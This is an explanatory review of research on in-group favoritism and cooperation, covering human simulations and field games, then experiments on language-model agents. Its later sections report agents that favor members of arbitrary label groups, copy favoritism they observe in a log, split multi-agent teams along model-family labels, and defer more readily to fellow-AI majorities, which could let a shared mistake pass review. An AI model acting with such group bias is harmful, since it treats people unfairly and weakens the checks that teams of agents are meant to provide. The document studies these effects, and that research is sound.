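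### Why might cooperation need both repeated dealings and rival groups?

Yamagishi attributes favoritism to repeated dealings rather than war. In his account, people bring a habit of treating insiders well to one-round games. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used computer simulations to test explanations based on repeated dealings, group competition, and both together.

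Their simulated people lived in 40 groups of 24 and played in pairs. One player transferred some of her endowment, and the other then transferred something back. Each transfer doubled in value. Each player had a rule for how much to send first and how to respond to any amount. More successful rules spread to later generations, with occasional mutations. The table gives examples of these rules with endowments of 10 units.

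| Response rule | Reply to 0 units | Reply to 10 units | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 2 | 10 | Both give 10 |
| De-escalating | 0 | 8 | Both give 0 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 8 | Both give 5 |

When the researchers allowed only escalating, de-escalating and exactly matching responses, repeated interactions produced lasting cooperation. When they also allowed ambiguous responses, cooperation often spread but always collapsed. Changing one number in either of the other rules in the table is enough to make it ambiguous.

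The collapse begins once everyone escalates and gives 10, because how they would respond to less then hardly matters and that part of the rule changes at random. Suppose one population would answer 0 units with 4 and another with 6, while both answer 10 with 10. They behave identically as long as everyone cooperates. But a player who gives one unit less loses 0.6 units from each partner in the first population and 0.4 in the second. After doubling, she loses 1.2 units in the first and 0.8 in the second, so keeping the unit leaves her better off only in the second.

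Ambiguous players can take over such a forgiving population, and de-escalating players then replace them. In the simulations, this still happened when each pair interacted 1,000 times instead of 100, and when transfers were quadrupled.

Competition between groups also failed to produce cooperation in most simulations without repeated dealings. It succeeded only when few people migrated, the group with more resources was very likely to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. Otherwise migrants carried the gains away, or the groups were too similar for the contest to favor cooperators. A successful group may also end up competing against groups descended from it, which are just as cooperative.

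Together, the two mechanisms often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone. Repeated dealings create a cooperative state that is profitable but fragile, and competition favors groups that remain in it. In the conquest example, repetition makes c very small, because a cooperator who meets other cooperators loses little or nothing, so even a small difference between groups is enough for cooperation to spread. In the simulations, differences between groups made up only 4–7% of the total variation in strategies.

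The players who evolved under both conditions started generously with insiders and escalated, but started low with outsiders and de-escalated. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups lived about 30 km apart and remembered no hostilities with each other. Participants played the game once for real money, with an anonymous partner whose group they knew. Each player had 5 kina, about half a high daily wage.

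First movers gave clearly more to insiders than to outsiders. Second movers, who stated how they would respond to each possible transfer, were more generous to insiders at every level. They escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders, as the combined model predicts. This pattern is more informative than the favoritism itself, because many theories predict favoritism.

### How much can a game reveal about evolution?

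The experiment in Papua New Guinea can distinguish between the histories that Efferson and colleagues simulated, but not between all possible histories. The participants deal with members of their own group throughout their lives, so they could have learned from experience to reward insiders. An inherited disposition, a local norm or a personal habit could each lead to the same choices in an anonymous game.

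The simulations also depend on facts about the past that nobody knows, such as how often people moved between groups. Better estimates of how many people died in ancient wars wouldn't settle the matter because, as Efferson and colleagues point out, we would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

The evidence from recent wars concerns a much shorter timescale. Burundi's war began at most 16 years before the experiments, so any change it caused in people's generosity cannot be genetic. People may still have an evolved tendency to support their group when it is under threat, and Bauer and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. But researchers would have to specify in advance which groups and which threats trigger the tendency. Otherwise the theory could fit both the rise in generosity in Sierra Leone and the fall in Belfast.

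Running the Papua New Guinea game in many societies, especially ones where people rarely deal with the same partner twice, would help distinguish learning from an inherited disposition. Learning is the more likely explanation if people escalate with insiders only in societies where they meet the same insiders repeatedly. If they do so everywhere, an inherited disposition becomes more plausible, but a norm that many societies share would produce the same result.

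## Do AI agents built on language models show the same effects?

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model and carries out the choice the model writes back. Many of these agents favor members of their own group, even when the group is only a label. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and its wording, and some recent models show almost no effect. Researchers have barely tested whether competition between groups makes agents cooperate more within their own group.

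Some researchers run these experiments because they want agents to stand in for human participants, which works only if the agents behave as people do. Others run them because companies now let teams of agents work together, and a group bias in those teams could do damage whether or not it resembles a human one.

### Do agents favor a minimal group?

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents a version of Tajfel's task. All ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and their instructions described them as middle-school students in Group A or Group B. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 1 was best for the first recipient and worst for the second, and column 7 treated both equally. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's group, that recipient was the first.

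The table shows the average column chosen. The three grids differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Two insiders | Insider and outsider | Insider and outsider, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| About 1 point | 6.8 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| About half a point | 6.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

In the middle grid, column 7 gives each person 12 points, while column 4 gives the insider 15 and the outsider 9. The bias was stronger when it took fewer points from the outsider. It remained when the researchers swapped the two rows, so the agents weren't just favoring low column numbers.

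The bias disappeared when the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the model learned from human writing both a group bias and a norm of treating people fairly that overrides the bias. They may be right, but the agents were already playing schoolchildren, so the word "human" may have served mainly as a hint that real people would receive the points. A slight bias returned after a notice that any supposed humans were simulated, which fits both explanations.

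The test also did not isolate the effect of labels, because the instructions told each agent that its own result depended on how many points others gave it. An agent might favor insiders because it expects them to do the same, which is how the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity explains favoritism in people.

### What happens when giving costs something?

Wang and colleagues' agents, like Tajfel's boys, gave away points they could not keep. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents still favor their own group when they can keep the points themselves. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies using 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group,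 and a log recorded the gifts. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, with or without the log.

The table shows how many more points insiders received than outsiders because of the label, and how much the log added to this gap. Each figure comes from eight societies.

| Model | Label alone, agent can't keep points | Label alone, agent can keep points | Added by the log, agent can keep points |
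|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect when they could not keep points for themselves. When they could, the median effect among these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. Chen concludes that the large effects in earlier studies of agents come mostly from using a task with no option to keep points.

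Part of the drop, though, came from agents giving away fewer points. In a follow-up test, agents that could keep points kept about four of the ten. If they had divided the other six in the same proportions as before, a gap of 6 points would have shrunk to 3.6. The gap in that test was about 2.6, so the agents also favored insiders somewhat less with each point they gave, but giving fewer points accounted for more of the change.

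The same problem affects the last column. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model, while most of those with a log kept fewer than three. An agent that gives away more points will show a larger gap even if it divides them in the same proportions.

The 2-point gap is also larger than the 0.6 to 0.7 points out of 10 that the meta-analysis of human experiments implies for dictator games and similar situations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chen's agents chose between an insider and an outsider in a single decision, which draws attention to the label.

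### Do agents copy what their group does?

To find out why the log mattered, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented ones. Chen did not show the group labels at the final decision, but the log identified both candidates and their groups. The table shows how many more points the insider received.

| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone divides equally | Own group favors the other group | Groups favor themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
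|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider after a log in which their own group had favored the outsider. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they observe in their group. This would also explain why Astra showed no bias in the real rounds. It always began by dividing the points equally, so its log never contained favoritism to copy.

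Repaying generosity could also produce much of this pattern, because if each group favors itself, insiders will have been more generous to the agent than outsiders. But 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favored the insider by at least 4.5 points when the log contained only the model's own past gifts, which left it nothing to repay. After real rounds, most models also favored strangers who carried their group's label and had never given anything to anyone.

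The stronger models still put a person's own record ahead of group membership, as the last column shows. The four smallest OpenAI models, however, favored the insider even when the insider had been stingy to them.

Conformity explains Opus 5.5's behavior less well, because the model copied its group's generosity toward outsiders but hardly copied favoritism toward insiders. Some models may therefore tend toward fairness, and observing others' behavior may shift that tendency in only one direction.

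### Does competition make agents cooperate more?

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested an idea from Efferson and colleagues' work on humans, that repeated interaction and group competition promote cooperation best when combined. The researchers ran three types of tournament, five times each, on each of three small open-weight models. In every tournament, six agents running on the same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

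In the first tournament, every agent played all the others for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played teammates as well as rivals and were instructed to aim for both a high personal score and a high team score.

| Model | Repeated dealings | Team competition | Both |
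|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined tournament, as Tonini and Galke had predicted. However, the design makes this result almost inevitable for a model that follows its instructions.

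In the game described in the agents' prompt, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got none. When teammates play each other, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting raises the team's total from 5 to 6 if its teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if its teammate defects. To raise its team's score, an agent should therefore always cooperate with teammates, whether or not there is a rival team.

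Only the combined tournament had both a team goal and matches between teammates, which made up 6 of its 15 matches. If Phi-4 cooperated with rivals 13% of the time, as in the second tournament, and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would produce the overall rate of 43%.

The instructions gave agents more reason to start by cooperating in the combined tournament, where two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, than when every opponent was a rival. This could affect even the first-round results, which look more convincing because agents did not yet know whom they were facing.

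The experiment's team-competition tournament also still had repeated rounds within each match, so it did not test competition alone. Another difference from the human theory is that the models never changed, whereas successful strategies spread over generations in Efferson and colleagues' simulations. A better test would give all agents the same team goal and compare how they treat teammates with and without a rival team.

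Chen's study provides a little evidence about conflict between groups. In one set of invented rounds, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. This treatment had no consistent effect on favoritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1.

### Can agents stand in for people?

Agents can sometimes closely reproduce the average results of human experiments. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated four experiments in which American Democrats and Republicans played dictator or trust games with members of either party. The simulations used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as helpful assistants. The models first wrote long life stories in the form of interviews, and the researchers then matched these fictional people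 to the real participants by age, income, party and other traits.

They also told the model what year it was and filtered out implausible or inconsistent answers. The table shows how much more money participants gave members of their own party, alongside simulated results from the model Mistral Small.

| Experiment | Real people | Simulation with date and filter | Simulation with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
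| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 1.14 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 1.12 |

The full method comes very close to the human results, but the last column shows that a simulation can look reasonable and still be very inaccurate. Without those results, a researcher would not know which simulation to believe.

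The simulations are perhaps more useful for suggesting what to test on people. The paper on the 2019 experiments suggested that favoritism was stronger than in earlier studies because American politics had become more hostile. But the 2019 instructions also differed, and ended with a reminder of the partner's party in bold. When Moon and colleagues put the later wording into the simulated 2014 dictator game, the gap grew from 0.72 to 1.77. Changing only the year raised it to 1.12. Randomly assigning real people to the two sets of instructions could test whether the wording matters as much for them.

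A model can also match people's average cooperation without making decisions the way they do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network, without rival groups. They chose Llama 4 from the nine models they tried because it came closest to the human results, with cooperation falling early and then leveling off. The resemblance is therefore partly a result of the selection.

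On a network where everyone had four neighbors, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents cooperated in 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The agents also followed different rules from people. After defecting, they responded to having more cooperative neighbors in the opposite way. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct the agents' rules.

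Agents can reproduce the totals from human experiments without revealing what causes them. This is a serious limitation for research on group identity, where rival theories often predict the same totals. For example, agents that reproduce the usual decline in public goods contributions can't show whether it happens in people because they imperfectly match each other's contributions or because they learn.

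#### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Tajfel's experiments appear in many textbooks, and a model trained on them may recognize the task and reproduce the known result. Wang and colleagues' version is especially easy to recognize because it uses students, two groups and a grid of payoffs. Tonini and Galke replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral ones, but a model could still recognize the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are standard in textbooks. The partisan experiments that Moon and colleagues simulated were already public.

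Chen argues that recitation can't explain the results with the invented logs, because a model repeating the textbook result would not favor outsiders after seeing its own group do so. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the criticism. But language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a log full of gifts to one side is likely to continue with another gift to that side. The behavior Chen calls conformity may be this kind of prediction, without the concern for approval or reputation that might lead a person to conform.

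Predicting unpublished human results would be a stronger test. Researchers could record the agents' choices first, then run the same experiment on people.

The effect can also depend on how the instructions are worded. Chen wrote them in four ways, and the size of the log's effect varied by more than 2 points for eight of the 15 OpenAI models. For GPT-4.1 mini, a plain-prose version reduced the effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. The nine stronger models showed an effect of more than 2 points under every wording, so the finding is more reliable for them. Human choices depend on wording too, but an effect that disappears when the rules are rephrased is weak evidence about people.

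### What if the agents' own bias matters?

An agent's bias can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't resemble a person. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from three to five model families, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game, the agents had up to 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they had to agree on whom to remove. Each agent sent messages to two others per round, and the researchers ran every version 50 times.

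In some runs, the agents saw which family each agent belonged to. The researchers then measured how closely the clusters of agents that influenced one another's votes matched these families, on a scale where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| Information about model families | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
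| Shuffled labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Agents followed the labels even when the labels were false, and color names also split the teams. Similarity between the models therefore can't explain most of the clustering.

The splits made agreement harder. With true labels, elections took about 40% more rounds and the agents generated about 80% more text. The success rate was 4% lower in teams of nine and about 15% lower in larger teams. In a team of nine with three equal families, a candidate needs seven votes, so two families voting together are still one vote short.

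These games are not social dilemmas, because no agent gains by refusing to cooperate. The labels may also have helped the agents coordinate rather than made them loyal to a group. Agents that must agree on a name, and know little else about one another, may use the most visible difference between them. Imagawa and colleagues' stag hunt similarly showed that a label can affect people's choices when their interests don't conflict.

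Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and showing only what each agent can do. Hiding the names worked in their games, but labels such as "programmer" and "reviewer" might also divide a team, and the researchers did not test this.

Bias can also affect whose answers agents accept. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that agents in a 2026 study followed a majority more readily when it shared their label, even an arbitrary one such as Blue or Green. The increase was largest when the majority were fellow AIs, but the agents did not discount the views of human majorities. An AI reviewer that defers to other AIs could let a shared mistake pass.

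Results from games may carry over to real work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models in six games, mostly with two groups of five and 50 simulations per model. Models that put more effort into a shared task in the games later produced more accurate scientific reports when working in teams, even after the researchers accounted for general ability. The researchers measured how cooperative the models were, not whether the models favored their own group, so whether group bias also predicts team performance remains untested.

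Agents would also need to be tested together. In simulations of 100 interacting agents, *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depended on both the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. Some populations divided along group lines, while others split into camps unrelated to the groups. Chen's results are another reason to test whole teams, because Astra divided points equally when its partners were equally fair but favored its own group after a log full of favoritism.
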